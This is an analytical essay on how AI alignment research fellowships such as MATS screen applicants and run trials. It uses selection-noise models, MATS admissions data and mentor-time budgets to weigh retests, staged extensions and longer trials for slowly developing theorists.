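A program could instead accept anyone who clears the bar on either occasion. This takes about 94 places, because around six people clear it both times. It finds about 21 capable people, while one look with the same number of places finds 19, so most of the gain comes from having more places. Averaging the two scores would find more capable people, about 25, but the slow developer who catches up would have a 19% chance of being accepted, compared with 25% under the either-occasion rule.

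Research on university admissions shows why the either-occasion rule does worse overall. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models students who can retake an entrance exam. It proves that keeping the best of several complete attempts gives a higher expected score than a single attempt, because it selects for good luck as well as ability. Combining the best result in each section inflates scores further. The gain goes mainly to students who can afford another attempt. An alignment program that counted an applicant's best score would similarly favour people with enough money and free time to keep applying.

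Assessments by different organisations can be more independent than repeated assessments by one. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models many firms that all want the most able applicants but have only noisy estimates of their ability. If the firms share one estimate, its errors exclude the same people everywhere. If each firm makes its own, an applicant is hired if at least one estimate clears the bar. As the number of firms grows, with the total number of places fixed, the firms together hire almost exactly the most able people, however noisy each firm's estimates are.

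The result holds only if very large errors are rare, as they are in a normal distribution, and there are many independent evaluators. A group of alignment reviewers who trained together, read the same work and consult the same referees probably provides fewer independent evaluations than it has members. Peng and Garg also found that independent evaluation gives a bigger advantage to people who submit many applications.

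Selection in several stages, such as MATS's form followed by interviews and work tests, usually gives a second look only to people who did well at first. Lagziel and Lehrer's *Dynamic screening* (2022) shows that adding such a stage can make selection worse when few people get through. In the paper's example, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a test that may be wrong by up to 0.25 picks the top 5%. If the top 10% instead go on to a second test, which may be wrong by up to 0.2, and the best half are chosen, the average value of those chosen is lower. This happens because the selector has to lower the first bar to fill the second stage, and the final choice ignores the first score. A program that kept both scores and weighed them properly would avoid this loss, since it could always give the second score no weight. The paper also proves that selection approaches perfection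 as the number of stages grows, if the errors are independent and each stage removes only a small share of the candidates.

Retesting only the borderline candidates would take fewer tests than retesting everyone. In *Efficient candidate screening*, as in many real hiring processes, the employer may accept, reject or order another test after each result. But slow developers usually score too low to be retested. If the program retested applicants with the top 20% of scores, it would include 57% of those with an ability of 2 who develop at the usual pace, but only 17% of equally able slow developers, so it would mostly recover people who had been unlucky on the first test.

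### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

The model's 5% base rate is an assumption, because nobody knows the true rate. The next table keeps r = 0.5 and 50 places but varies the number of capable applicants.

| Capable applicants, of 1,000 | Found | Missed by mistake | Missed for lack of places | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 64% |
| 50 | 12 | 38 | 0 | 76% |
| 100 | 19 | 31 | 50 | 81% |
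| 200 | 29 | 21 | 150 | 85% |

The shares are calculated from unrounded figures. In every row, the screen misses most capable applicants, but the number of misses ranges from about 6 to about 171, so the model can't be used to estimate how many good researchers the field is losing. The choice of remedy depends on the base rate. If only ten applicants are capable, a perfect test would find them all, and the program already has more than enough places for them. If 200 are capable, a perfect test would fill the program after recovering only 21 of the 171 misses. The value of r is also uncertain, since MATS can measure correlations with later performance only among people it accepted.

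Talent may also be heavily skewed, so that a few people do most of the valuable work. If people keep the same ranks, this doesn't change how many capable people a screen misses, but it does change how much value is lost. If each extra standard deviation of ability multiplies the expected value of a person's work by about seven, the ablest 50 applicants would account for about 64% of the value in the whole pool. A screen with r = 0.5 and 50 places would capture about 26%. Raising r to 0.7 would increase that to about 40%, and offering 100 places with the original test would increase it to about 39%, so the two changes are still about equally good. A noisy screen does better by value than by headcount because the very best applicants are more likely to pass, but missing one of them loses much more value. At r = 0.5, someone three standard deviations above average is still more likely to be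 rejected than accepted.

Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, proved a more general result that doesn't assume a normal distribution. When the number of places is fixed, reducing the noise in an assessment can't lower the share of selected people who exceed any given standard of quality. This holds however skewed talent is, and even if the errors are related to ability, as they would be if the most original thinkers also tended to develop slowly. But the proof assumes that all parts of the error shrink by the same proportion, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a test that removes luck but still penalizes slowness as much as before will help slow developers.

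The last assumption is that a program discovers ability rather than creates it, but how many people would succeed depends on the support they get. If three months of funding would turn 50 applicants into good researchers and two years would turn 100, then offering two years raises the base rate from 5% to 10%. The program then finds 19 good researchers instead of 12, but misses 81 instead of 38, even though the screen is just as accurate. If support made everyone equally good, choosing between applicants would be pointless and only the number of places would matter. So if support creates ability, there is less reason to improve the test, but still reason to add places.

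The value of a second look also depends on what happens between the two. The slow developer's chance rose to 25% under the either-occasion rule because they had caught up by the second occasion. Someone who spends the interval in an unrelated full-time job and has no one to discuss the subject with may still be just as far behind. Their chance of passing at least once would then be about 6%.

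## What do the selection records of alignment programs show about missed people?

The screen's accuracy in the 1,000-applicant model was an assumption. MATS (2026) has some real figures. It is a set of 31 short analyses of who applied to the fellowship, who got in and how mentors rated them. It is dated 10 May 2026, has no named author and is on a general hosting address, not MATS's own website. It looks like internal work because it uses anonymised records from five cohorts and ends with recommendations for choosing the autumn 2026 fellows. An AI system may have done some of the analysis, since one part mentions a file of the kind people use to instruct Anthropic's coding assistant.

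The selection stages it describes fit MATS's public account of summer 2026 admissions. But the written summaries sometimes contradict their own tables. The text of MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree as growing, but in the table it falls from 44% to 35%. Where the two disagree, the table is probably more reliable, though neither is as authoritative as a signed and checked report.

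### Who got through in summer 2026

Summer 2026 was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving most of the work to each stream. A language model first removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the rest against a rubric. From those who advanced, mentors drew up ranked lists of the people they wanted. The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

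| | All applicants | Ticked Empirical | Ticked Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,592 | 600 |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 638 | 229 |
| On at least one mentor's list | 189 | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 | 36 |

Central grading removed the most people, 1,187 of the 1,991 who passed the first screen. Mentors then left 615 of the remaining 804 off their lists. The 63 listed people who got no offer went on a waiting list. They are the most likely to have been missed for lack of places, although mentors may have had doubts about the people at the bottom of their lists. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd, who helps run it, wrote that many of those it rejected were "very proficient researchers or engineers". In summer 2026, only 5.7% of applicants got an offer.

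The shortage of places seems to have been worse for people interested in theory. Mentors listed about a third of the Theory applicants who reached them, compared with 23% of the Empirical applicants. But 39 of the 75 listed Theory applicants (52%) got no offer, compared with 40 of the 147 listed Empirical applicants (27%). If the listed Theory applicants were really theorists, mentors found more theorists worth considering than the program could take, and extra mentors would have helped more than a better test.

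But applicants could tick several tracks, and they ticked about 1.6 on average. Only 19 offers went to people who hadn't ticked Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 offers to Theory applicants went to people who had ticked both. Some of those offers may have come from experimental streams. By the same subtraction, at least 33 of the 75 listed Theory applicants had also ticked Empirical. So we can't tell from the totals how many people wanted to do purely theoretical work, let alone how many good ones MATS turned away.

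### What the central score rewards

MATS gives a scoring formula only for the empirical track. Research skills count for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Technical execution is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics makes up 7% of the total score and engineering 28%.

The formula also marks down applicants from other fields. It multiplies the research-skills mark by 0.85 if their experience is in a field adjacent to the streams they chose, and by 0.60 if it is in a distant one. The total runs from 0 to 4. If each component does too, an outstanding researcher from a distant field loses 0.8 points. This discount could be sensible when hiring for an experimental project, but it would be harmful when assessing someone whose value lies in bringing ideas from another field.

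It is unclear whether the formula affected theorists. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that all 2,203 applicants have an empirical score on file, including those who never ticked Empirical, but theory applicants may have advanced on a different rubric.

Some evidence suggests that the score is a poor match for what theoretical mentors want. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* correlates the score with each stream's ranking of its applicants, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a complete reversal. The correlation was −0.52 for ARC and 0.00 for Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who work on the mathematics of how neural networks learn. It was 0.15 for Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, and 0.25 for Richard Ngo, another conceptual researcher. For Roger Grosse, by contrast, it was 0.88.

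These lists contained between 5 and 13 people, and with so few, chance alone often produces correlations as far from zero as the theorists'. They also included only people who had reached the mentors. If the theorists wanted something the score doesn't measure, and the score was used to choose whom they saw, then some of the people they would have liked best never reached them.

MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test that came closer to measuring conceptual judgement, in which 393 applicants to empirical streams assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors listed 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. Test results were almost uncorrelated with the central score (0.03).

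If that were true of all applicants, central grading would have removed people with good research taste at the same rate as everyone else, about 60%. The true figure could be lower, because nearly everyone who took the test had already done well on the central score, and correlations are weaker in groups selected that way. Also, no one has shown that a single exercise measures research taste. But most applicants had been rejected before the test, so someone who would have excelled at it could be rejected without taking it.

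### Why no rejected applicant was on a list

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors listed none of the 892 empirical-track applicants whom MATS stopped before mentor review. Because these applicants never reached mentor review, the figure doesn't show whether central grading rejected anyone worth having.

But mentors could list only people who had applied to their stream. Of the 1,683 people who ticked Empirical, 791 applied to a stream and the other 892 did not. (The table above gives 638 because it counts the stages differently.) Mentors had contact with only 11 of the 892, such as an interview or a work test. The absence of these 892 people from the mentors' lists is therefore not evidence that the screening missed no one.

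Low scorers who did reach mentors are more informative. Of the 1,010 empirical-track applicants in the bottom three-fifths by score, about 260 still applied to a stream, some through another track and some by special routes. Mentors listed 22 of them (8%), compared with 97 of the 337 top-fifth applicants who reached mentors (29%). At the same 8% rate, mentors would have listed about 63 of the other 750 low scorers. That estimate is probably too high, because low scorers who advanced tended to have something else in their favour, such as an excellent coding test, but it is a more reasonable starting point than zero.

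The same data count against the analysts' proposal to automatically reject anyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach mentor review. The analysts' reason was that mentors almost never list these people, but that is wrong. In the table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, about 33 of the 130 people mentors listed were in the bottom 40%, so a cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed a quarter of the people mentors wanted. Some of them probably came in by special routes, which MATS could keep open.

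These figures all show which people mentors wanted. To find out whether a screen picks people who do well, MATS has to look at how those people did after they arrived.

### How well applications predicted ratings

Mentors rate their fellows during the program. In May 2026 the summer cohort had just been chosen, so the available ratings come from earlier cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports R², the share of the variation in fellows' ratings that a statistical model can explain from their applications. R² was 0.08 for a sample of 57 fellows from cohort 7.0, 0.34 for 67 fellows from 8.0 and 0.26 for 55 fellows from 9.0.

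The analysts say that applications explain less than 25% of the variation, but two of the three figures contradict this. The sample sizes are also uncertain, since the overview in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37 and 58 for the first two cohorts.

The raw figures are also too high, because a model with many predictors and few people will fit coincidental patterns. The model for the 7.0 cohort used about five predictors, including a coding score and education. Five columns of random numbers would, on average, account for about 9% of the variation among 57 fellows, so the actual 8% is no evidence that those applications predicted anything. For the later cohorts, the analysts added four scores from human reviewers, making about nine predictors. The standard adjustment for the number of predictors brings the three figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%. The summary's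 25% is therefore about right after this correction.

In the two later cohorts, the adjusted figures correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34 between the best combination of application features and the mentor's rating. That is roughly the accuracy the earlier model assumed. But analysts fitted that combination afterwards to fellows who had already got in, and MATS didn't use it to choose them.

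The effect of MATS's switch to a language model on the accuracy of its selection is unknown. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, human reviewers' scores alone had an R² of 0.16 and 0.18 in two past cohorts. A simplified version of the automated grading had an R² of 0.05 and 0.06, little more than random numbers would produce. The analysts warn that this comparison is unfair to the new system because they tested only its counts of each applicant's skills, not the full rubric.

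They also conclude that a screen can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, since ranking strong applicants against one another is mostly guesswork. The evidence that such ranking is mostly guesswork is fairly good, but there is no evidence that a screen can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, because applicants at the bottom never entered the program and so never received a rating.

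### What happens when you study only the people who got in

Leaving out the lowest-scoring applicants also weakens correlations among those who remain. A fellowship run by Yale's effective altruism group shows how this range restriction can mislead. McCurdy and Woodside compared applicants' scores with their later engagement and found no correlation. They had looked into this after noticing that a few fellows who barely got in became extremely involved. They inferred that some rejected applicants might have done so too, and tentatively advised other groups with enough capacity to be less selective.

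A reader suggested that range restriction might explain the result. The reply said the group had interviewed 37 people in autumn 2018, 22 in spring 2019, 30 that autumn, 22 in spring 2020 and 40 in summer 2020. With around 15 places, the group was fairly selective in the largest rounds but admitted most applicants in spring. The reader answered that the restriction might start earlier, because the people who choose to apply may already be alike in whatever matters.

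Suppose scores correlate at 0.5 with later engagement across all applicants, both are normally distributed, and the group admits strictly by score. Among those admitted, the correlation would be about 0.37 in the spring rounds and 0.31 in the most selective ones. The group would probably have noticed that with perhaps 75 fellows. If the correlation across all applicants were 0.3, it would shrink to about 0.2 among those admitted, and the group could easily have missed it in a sample of 75. So Yale's result is decent evidence that its scores were not very accurate, but weak evidence that they were useless. The result also concerns enthusiasm for a student group rather than skill at research.

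MATS is much more selective. If it chose fellows strictly by one score at its summer 2026 offer rate, a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants would shrink to about 0.21 among fellows. In a cohort of 60 or 70, chance alone would fairly often produce a correlation that large.

MATS measured how often a randomly chosen applicant on a mentor's list had a higher central score than a randomly chosen applicant on no list, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 82% among all empirical-track applicants and 68% among those who reached mentors. The 68% probably understates how well the score predicts mentors' preferences across all applicants, because most low scorers had already been removed (range restriction). The 82% overstates it, because central grading had made it almost impossible for low scorers to appear on a list, whatever mentors would have thought of them.

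### The coding test

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a commercial programming test that applicants took in the three cohorts before summer 2026. In those cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had outscored a randomly chosen one who wasn't admitted 71%, 70% and 78% of the time. But among fellows, test scores and mentors' ratings correlated at −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analysts call this a paradox and recommend dropping the test or giving it less weight.

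Range restriction could hide a modest benefit, and the analysts did not correct for it. Selection could also make the correlations slightly negative. Applicants who got in with weak coding scores must usually have impressed reviewers in some other way, perhaps with an excellent research record. Among fellows, weaker programmers will therefore tend to be stronger in other respects, and their ratings could be just as good even if programming helps. Nivard described the same kind of distortion in studies of elite performers.

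In the 8.0 cohort, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety (a correlation of −0.33). We would expect this if knowing the subject well could make up for weak programming in an application. But the correlation was −0.18 in 7.0 and about zero in 9.0, so the pattern isn't consistent.

The results therefore don't show that the test is useless for choosing experimenters, and there was little reason to expect it to help with choosing theorists. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to check more applicants' software engineering ability before mentors saw them. Any theorist screened out by such a check would have been an avoidable miss, since a program can easily exempt theory streams from a programming test.

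Engineering tests may favour the wrong people for theoretical work. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a five-hour take-home test that Anthropic and OpenAI used for a joint stream in summer 2026. Among the 87 people who completed it, those with higher mathematics marks on their applications tended to do worse. The central score had almost no correlation with the results (0.05). Everyone who took the test had already passed several screens, so both findings could partly reflect that earlier selection.

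### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors give separate marks for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. None of these directly measures the originality or depth of a fellow's ideas. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in four cohorts. The figure would be about 25% if the four marks were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. The average correlation between two marks is therefore around 0.5 or 0.6.

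The analysts attribute this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general opinion of someone affects every mark. It could equally be that able people are good at several things, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations. If there is a halo effect, a fellow with deep ideas who is slow to run experiments may lose marks for knowledge as well as execution.

Reviewers who score the research plans that fellows write during the program often disagree with the fellows' mentors. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are its abbreviations for those plans) reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between plan scores and mentors' ratings in successive cohorts. A good plan and a good summer's work may be different achievements, but if the two assessments are meant to measure the same ability, at least one of them does it badly.

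Timing is a bigger problem, because ratings come too early for slow developers. Suppose MATS admits one who spends the summer reading, arguing and abandoning ideas. The mentor may fairly give them a low rating. That person then counts as a poor choice in MATS's data, and if MATS tunes its screen to predict ratings, the screen will get better at rejecting people like them. R² could then rise even as MATS missed more slow developers. Average ratings have barely changed over four cohorts, but they can't reveal a change in the number of slow developers.

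Judging fellows by their publications allows more time for results to appear. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 12 of 87 fellows from the 9.0 cohort had published after about six months, compared with 26 of 42 from 6.0 after about two years. In the two cohorts where reviewers scored applicants' earlier publications, that score was the strongest predictor of later ones. The score is useful for finding people who publish, but it favours applicants from fields where publishing is easy, and conceptual alignment research has not been one of those fields.

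MATS acknowledged part of the timing problem when it discussed its summer 2023 program, saying that a fellow's research and career could be judged three to 12 months after the program at the earliest. It also considered it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of the impact. If so, recognising those few matters much more than predicting ratings across a whole cohort, and a study of 60 fellows can't show whether a screen would recognise them.

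### Following up the people who didn't get in

MATS's surveys of later careers cover the people it accepted. A 2024 analysis included 72 alumni. A 2025 survey had 123 self-selected respondents, and the analysts warn that it over-represents successful and engaged people. The selection records show rejected applicants' progress only if they applied again.

MATS might not need a survey to take a first look at the applicants it rejected. It received 4,812 completed applications across cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, can link one person's records across cohorts, and keeps a tracker of publications by former fellows. It could search for publications by rejected applicants in the same way. Finding good work would reveal some definite mistakes, but finding none would prove little, because rejection may itself have stopped the work and much conceptual research appears outside journals.

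Programs can also learn from their borderline decisions, as McCurdy and Woodside tried to do. People who barely got in resemble people who barely didn't, except that they received the program's support. If the people who barely got in do as well as the program's top choices, the applicants just below the cutoff would probably have done well too. This comparison takes little work and avoids the problem that rejected applicants had no support. But it applies only near the cutoff, and a slow developer is likely to have scored well below it.

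## Are longer trials worth the mentor time they take?

If three months is too short to tell whether someone will become a good conceptual researcher, a program could wait longer before deciding. Its mentors would then have less time for other newcomers and for their own research. A longer trial is worth the time only if mentors find more good researchers through it than they could through several shorter ones.

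### What extra months could reveal

The most detailed case for longer trials comes from Dovetail, a small group that works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the group's founder describes paying four fellows for about 1,000 hours of research over three months. They spent most of that time getting up to speed, as did participants in an earlier project the founder led. The fellows wrote four explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, but no papers. The founder kept them on for another four months, expecting a much better chance of results.

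The founder thinks experimental projects fit into three months because people can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write up even a disappointing answer. Agent foundations seems to take longer. But the founder knows of people who got similar results in three months, and the founder had not produced a result of their own in three years of research. The fellows' slow progress may therefore have had as much to do with how the founder ran the project as with the subject.

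Dovetail estimated in later advertisements that newcomers need about six weeks to understand how the main concepts relate to the research problems. A 12-week trial would then leave six weeks for research and a year would leave 46, nearly eight times as much research time in a trial a little over four times as long. Six weeks is enough to try one idea, but a year also gives the mentor time to see whether the fellow notices if that idea fails, works out why and thinks of a better one.

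A longer trial may also give fellows less reason to rush. A fellow who expects a verdict in week ten is better off picking a small problem that will look finished by then. The theory track at MATS asks for a concrete output by the end of the program, such as a paper, a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result. A good conceptual write-up is possible in 12 weeks, but a fellow who is still discarding bad ideas may have little to write up.

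Extending a trial adds less information if all the evidence comes from one mentor, who may misunderstand a fellow's approach in March and still misunderstand it in December.

### Why programs keep trials short

MATS regards mentor time as its main constraint and has written that it would rather risk turning away a strong participant than admit a weak one. When it surveyed mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said another fellow would have slowed progress on their own projects. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, calls high-quality mentorship a serious bottleneck for the field.

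MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That is 1.2 fellows per mentor, so a mentor who keeps one person for a year may have no room for a newcomer.

A longer trial also delays rejections. Someone who could have learned in March that conceptual research didn't suit them may not learn it until December, after turning down other work.

### A mentor's budget

Suppose a mentor has 312 hours for trials and gives each person two hours a week. A 12-week trial takes 24 hours and a year-long one takes 104, so the mentor can run 13 short trials or three long ones. A trial "finds" a good researcher if the person would become one with support and the mentor recognises this by the end.

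If a short trial finds someone with probability p and a year-long trial does so with probability P, the two plans find 13p and 3P people on average. The year-long trials do better only if

P > (13/3) × p, or about 4.3 × p

If short trials succeed 10% of the time, year-long trials have to succeed more than 43% of the time to produce more successes for the same mentor time. If short trials succeed more than 23% of the time (3/13), year-long trials produce fewer successes for that time even if they never fail.

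If both plans admit the same mix of people, those who will never become good researchers take up the same share of mentor time in each, so the comparison depends only on how many of the good ones mentors recognise. Suppose that in 12 weeks mentors recognise half of those who develop at the usual pace but only 5% of slow developers, while in a year they recognise 80% and 60% respectively. Even then, slow developers would have to make up more than 78% of the good researchers in the program before year-long trials identified more good researchers for the same mentor time.

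A staged plan needs much less to go right. The mentor runs eight short trials (192 hours), then keeps six of the eight people for another 40 weeks at half an hour a week (120 hours). Compared with 13 short trials, this gives up five newcomers in exchange for six continuations. If each continuation has a probability d of finding a good researcher whom the first 12 weeks missed, the staged plan finds 8p + 6d people. That is more than 13p if

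d > (5/6) × p

With p at 10%, a continuation has to succeed only 8.3% of the time.

The next table assumes that 40% of those admitted would become good researchers, as in the invented program at the start. It also assumes that a mentor can recognise 80% of them after a year at two hours a week, and can use a lightly supervised continuation to recognise 40% of the good researchers whom the short trial missed. The mentor offers the continuation only to people whose ability is still in doubt.

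| Good researchers recognised within 12 weeks | Found by 13 short trials | Found by 3 year-long trials | Found by the staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Under these assumptions, the staged plan beats short trials if fewer than about 36% of the good researchers can be recognised within 12 weeks. Nobody has measured the actual percentage for conceptual work, or shown that half an hour a week is enough to recognise anyone.

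The result also depends on who continues. Mentors are usually most eager to keep the people who have already impressed them. If those people take some of the six places, the staged plan's figure in the middle row falls to 1.6, the same as for short trials. Keeping them may be a good use of money, but it doesn't recover anyone whom screening would otherwise miss.

### Fewer places make it harder to get in

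A program with fewer places can be more selective. In the earlier model of 1,000 applicants, where the screen had a validity of 0.5, 24% of the 50 people accepted were capable. The same mentors could run only 11 or 12 year-long trials, and about 35% of the people accepted for those would be capable. For the longer trials to identify as many capable people, mentors would have to recognise capable participants about three times as often in a year as in 12 weeks, instead of 4.3 times as often.

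But a higher bar is worse for slow developers. In that model, a very able slow developer had about a 3% chance of getting one of the 50 places. The staged plan has room for about 31 people, which lowers the chance to 1.5%, and year-long trials lower it to 0.4%. To make up for the lower chance of getting into a year-long trial, this person, once admitted, would have to be between six and seven times as likely to win recognition in a year as in 12 weeks. A program that replaced its short trials with long ones to help slow developers could easily find fewer of them.

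### The MATS extension of spring 2024

MATS already runs something like the staged plan. After its winter program, it offered a four-month extension that ran from April to July 2024. Fifty fellows applied and MATS accepted 36, or 72%. The winter cohort had 63 fellows, so if all the applicants came from it, 13 didn't apply.

MATS based its decisions on the mentor's endorsement, the quality of the fellow's research plan and whether the fellow had secured independent funding. Former fellows and contractors judged the plans. The funding generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, so a fellow often had to convince a mentor, the reviewers and a funder.

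The endorsement may not have distinguished much between the fellows. When MATS asked that winter's mentors how strongly they believed each fellow should get support to continue, the average answer was 8.1 out of 10.

None of the criteria required a finished result, so a fellow who had spent ten weeks abandoning ideas could in principle continue. But by then they needed something other people could assess. A clear plan for an experiment is easier to assess than a half-formed theory, so this requirement probably favoured fellows whose work was already easy for outsiders to read and judge.

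MATS also said the extension should help fellows produce legible work, and recommended planning projects around conference deadlines. The deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, was 22 May, about seven weeks after the extension began.

Later evidence suggests that reviews of research plans may be noisy as well as biased. In three later cohorts, MATS found correlations of 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04 between fellows' plan scores and whether they went on to publish. Publication is a poor measure of conceptual work, and the scoring rules varied between cohorts. Still, some of the 14 fellows MATS turned down in 2024 may have been unlucky with their reviewers. MATS didn't report which criterion those fellows failed or what they did next.

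Mentors usually met fellows less often during the extension than during the main program, though MATS gives no figure in hours. Former fellows advised their successors to plan for a mentor's absence. The extension therefore spread mentor time over a longer period, as the staged plan does, but it also gave mentors fewer chances to revise their opinion of a fellow.

The fellows valued the extra months. They generally felt that they had only just built up momentum in the ten-week program and were far from having publishable results. About 75% published a paper, blog post or code from the extension. MATS also reports that 57% had a paper accepted, but is inconsistent about whether that is a share of all the fellows or only of those who published. These results show that selected fellows finished work when they had more time, but not whether the extension revealed any good researchers whom mentors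 had doubted in March.

MATS has since made its extension longer and easier to get. It now arranges the funding, so fellows no longer have to persuade an outside grantmaker. In January 2026, MATS said it chose fellows for the extension based on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of the work fellows submit during the program. About 75% of fellows continued, compared with 36 of 63 (57%) in 2024.

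The extension decision can't account for many of MATS's misses, because at most a quarter of each cohort stops there, including people who leave for a job. In summer 2026, by contrast, about 94% of applicants never got an offer, and a longer or more generous extension would not help them.

### Longer places for theorists in 2026

Few other programs offer theorists a long trial. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) recruits researchers from fields such as mathematics, neuroscience and philosophy. Its winter fellowship, which starts in Cape Town in November, lasts about three months. PrincInt has also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions at the Fields Institute in Toronto, on the mathematics of how neural networks learn and how people can interpret them.

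Iliad, which organises programs in mathematical alignment research, splits its training into stages. According to Iliad's *Announcing*, applicants can take a one-month taught course called the Intensive, and those who do excellently can move on to a three-month fellowship with a mentor. In August, MATS announced a Residency of up to two years, with the first residents due to start in early 2027.

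| Program | Length | Places | Mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, then 6 or 12 months for most | 120 in summer 2026 | At least an hour a week in the first 12 weeks |
| PIBBSS winter fellowship | About 3 months | About 20 | A dedicated mentor each |
| Iliad Fellowship, summer 2026 | 3 months | Not announced | Individual research with a mentor |
| Dovetail, summer 2026 | 10 weeks, longer if funding allowed | About 4 to 6 | Two leaders, 2 to 5 meetings a week |
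| Fields Institute postdoc | 2 years | Not announced | Mathematicians and AI safety researchers |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | Up to 30 a year | Advisers at key milestones |

The longest places go to people with a research record. The Residency is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, though it accepts unpublished work and doesn't require credentials. MATS says its Bridge track, for people moving into AI safety from other fields, is not for those new to research. Principles of Intelligence has also listed a six-to-12-month affiliate program for established researchers. These places may suit a slow developer who already has several years of work to show, but they won't help one whom every program has turned away.

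Dovetail's 2025 fellowship came closest to a long trial for newcomers. Dovetail described the ten weeks as an extended work trial, after which it would keep some fellows for a year. It planned to choose them partly by how well their interests matched its research and how well they fitted into the group. This is reasonable for a small team, but it means Dovetail could let go of someone it recognised as a good researcher. Its 2026 grant required it to finish the fellowship by mid-August and let it promise an extension only if it found more money. Funding can therefore limit a trial even if a mentor is willing to continue.

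A long position can also contain many short trials. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes a 12-week review cycle for all three Residency tracks. The Anchor track is for independent researchers with long-term projects, and MATS promises not to let an arbitrary writing schedule interfere with their work. But MATS's *How it works* says that reviewers will look for demonstrated progress and evidence they can examine. If residents fear those reviews, they will have the same reason as a fellow in week ten to choose quick, tidy projects. A yearly review would weaken this incentive but let a failing project run longer.

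### Making mentors' time go further

MATS's research managers help fellows plan, get past obstacles and work with their mentors. Fellows estimate that this help lets them get 18% more done on average. Filan points out that a manager with about six fellows would then add roughly as much work as one more fellow (6 × 18% = 108%), but thinks it plausible, not obvious, that the numbers can be taken at face value. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow gave a lower estimate, 10%, and the median mentor reported gaining four productive hours. Four hours is a sixth of the mentor time budgeted above for a short trial.

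All of these figures are people's own estimates, and none measures how well anyone recognises talent. Research managers know fellows well and could serve as extra judges, but they would probably hear less about fellows' problems if they helped decide on extensions. MATS has deliberately kept support separate from evaluation so that fellows can bring up problems they would hide from a mentor.

Peers can help too. Dovetail's fellows arranged meetings to read papers and textbooks together, which the founder found very useful. But each fellow had chosen a different project, and the founder couldn't keep up with the technical details of all four. In retrospect, the founder would have encouraged more overlap and asked fellows to present their projects to one another. Overlap would let a mentor follow more people in the same hours, but it would leave less room for a fellow whose ideas don't resemble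 anyone else's. MATS plans to give Anchor residents check-ins with a peer every two weeks, starting in the second research block. Nobody seems to have measured whether arrangements like these help mentors find good researchers.

Alternatively, several experts could each hold a few conversations with a candidate, the method that most of the experts interviewed for MATS in 2024 preferred. Four experts who each spend three hours with someone use 12 hours in total, half as many as a short trial takes, so the 312 hours would cover 26 people. If each expert's judgement has a validity of 0.5, the average of the four has a validity of about 0.76 if their errors are independent, but only about 0.59 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

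Better judgement of present ability doesn't help someone whose ability hasn't developed yet, as the earlier model showed. Spreading the same conversations over a year might help, because the experts could see how the person had changed. The Residency will use advisers similarly, at admission and milestones rather than for daily supervision, but only for people who already have a record.

Some programs save mentor time by adding a stage before the main program. Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, planned a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates before choosing some of them for the full program, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). Both this phase and Iliad's Intensive give candidates more chance to show their ability than an application form does. But candidates still have to do well within about a month, so these stages are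 more likely to identify a capable person with a weak CV than someone who develops slowly.

### When a longer trial fails

The staged plan saves mentor time by using more of the participants' time. It takes 336 weeks of participants' time in total, compared with 156 for either thirteen short trials or three year-long ones.

The staged plan also costs more. MATS pays fellows $1,600 a week during the main program and, in its autumn 2026 announcement, offered $7,680 a month during the extension. At those rates, stipends would come to about $250,000 for 13 short trials and about $579,000 for the staged plan. If 12 weeks is enough to recognise 10% of the good researchers, the staged plan identifies 0.7 more of them, at an extra cost of about $470,000 each. If 12 weeks is enough to recognise 30%, the extra cost rises to about $2 million each. These figures leave out housing, computing and staff,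 but also any useful work that participants do in the extra months.

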